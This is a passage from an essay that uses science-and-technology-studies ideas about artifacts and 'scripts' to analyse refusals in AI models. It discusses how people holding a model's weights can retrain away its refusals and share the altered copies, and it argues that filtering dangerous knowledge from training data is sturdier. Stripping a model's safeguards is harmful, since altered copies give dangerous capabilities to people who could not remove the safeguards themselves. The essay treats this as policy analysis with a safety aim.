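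People who study AI models can make two mistakes here. They can infer a developer's purpose from a refusal, but a commercial motive, which is Zajko's explanation, and a concern for public safety would often produce the same refusal, just as prejudice and a taste for scenic roads could produce the same bridge. They can also infer an effect from a design. A model's score on a refusal test, like the clearance of an overpass, is an exact figure that doesn't show who gets through by another route.

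Joerges goes further, arguing that the effects of buildings and devices depend on who has the authority to say how others may use them, and depend on physical form only "in the most trivial senses." The ban on buses supports this view, but the seat-belt interlock doesn't, because the interlock itself raised belt use a great deal, even if laws later raised it more.

The word "script" can also mislead by suggesting that people intended everything an artifact does. Verbeek notes in *Artifacts and Attachment* that Akrich and Latour derive scripts from acts of inscription, which only people can perform, but that things often do more than anyone intended. That is especially true of a model trained on trillions of words that no one person has read. A model's script is best understood as what the developer assumed and tried to build in, and it may explain only a small part of how the model behaves.

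### What survives these objections

Akrich's method holds up best because she compared what designers expected with what users did, rather than inferring purposes from the object. Researchers make a similar comparison when they retrain a model and test it again. Their experiments have an advantage over the bridge story because anyone with the weights can repeat them.

The effort needed to undo a norm also remains a measure of its strength, but for models that measure has to account for sharing, since one person can remove the norm and distribute the modified model. The heavy knob on the hotel key worked because every guest had to carry one. It would have failed if one guest could have made a light key and given everybody a copy. Making refusals a little harder to remove is therefore a poor strategy when many people want them removed.

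The case for leaving the most dangerous knowledge out of a model is stronger when people can share altered copies. Many people want a model that will write violent or sexual fiction, so somebody will pay to remove the refusals, whatever the cost. The altered model will often answer questions about weapons too, which gives free access to people who could never have removed those refusals themselves. If the developer filtered out the relevant virology, however, the demand for fiction would not lead anyone to restore it. Someone would have to want that knowledge in particular, and far fewer people would share the cost of restoring it. Once restored, though, a copy could still spread like any other.
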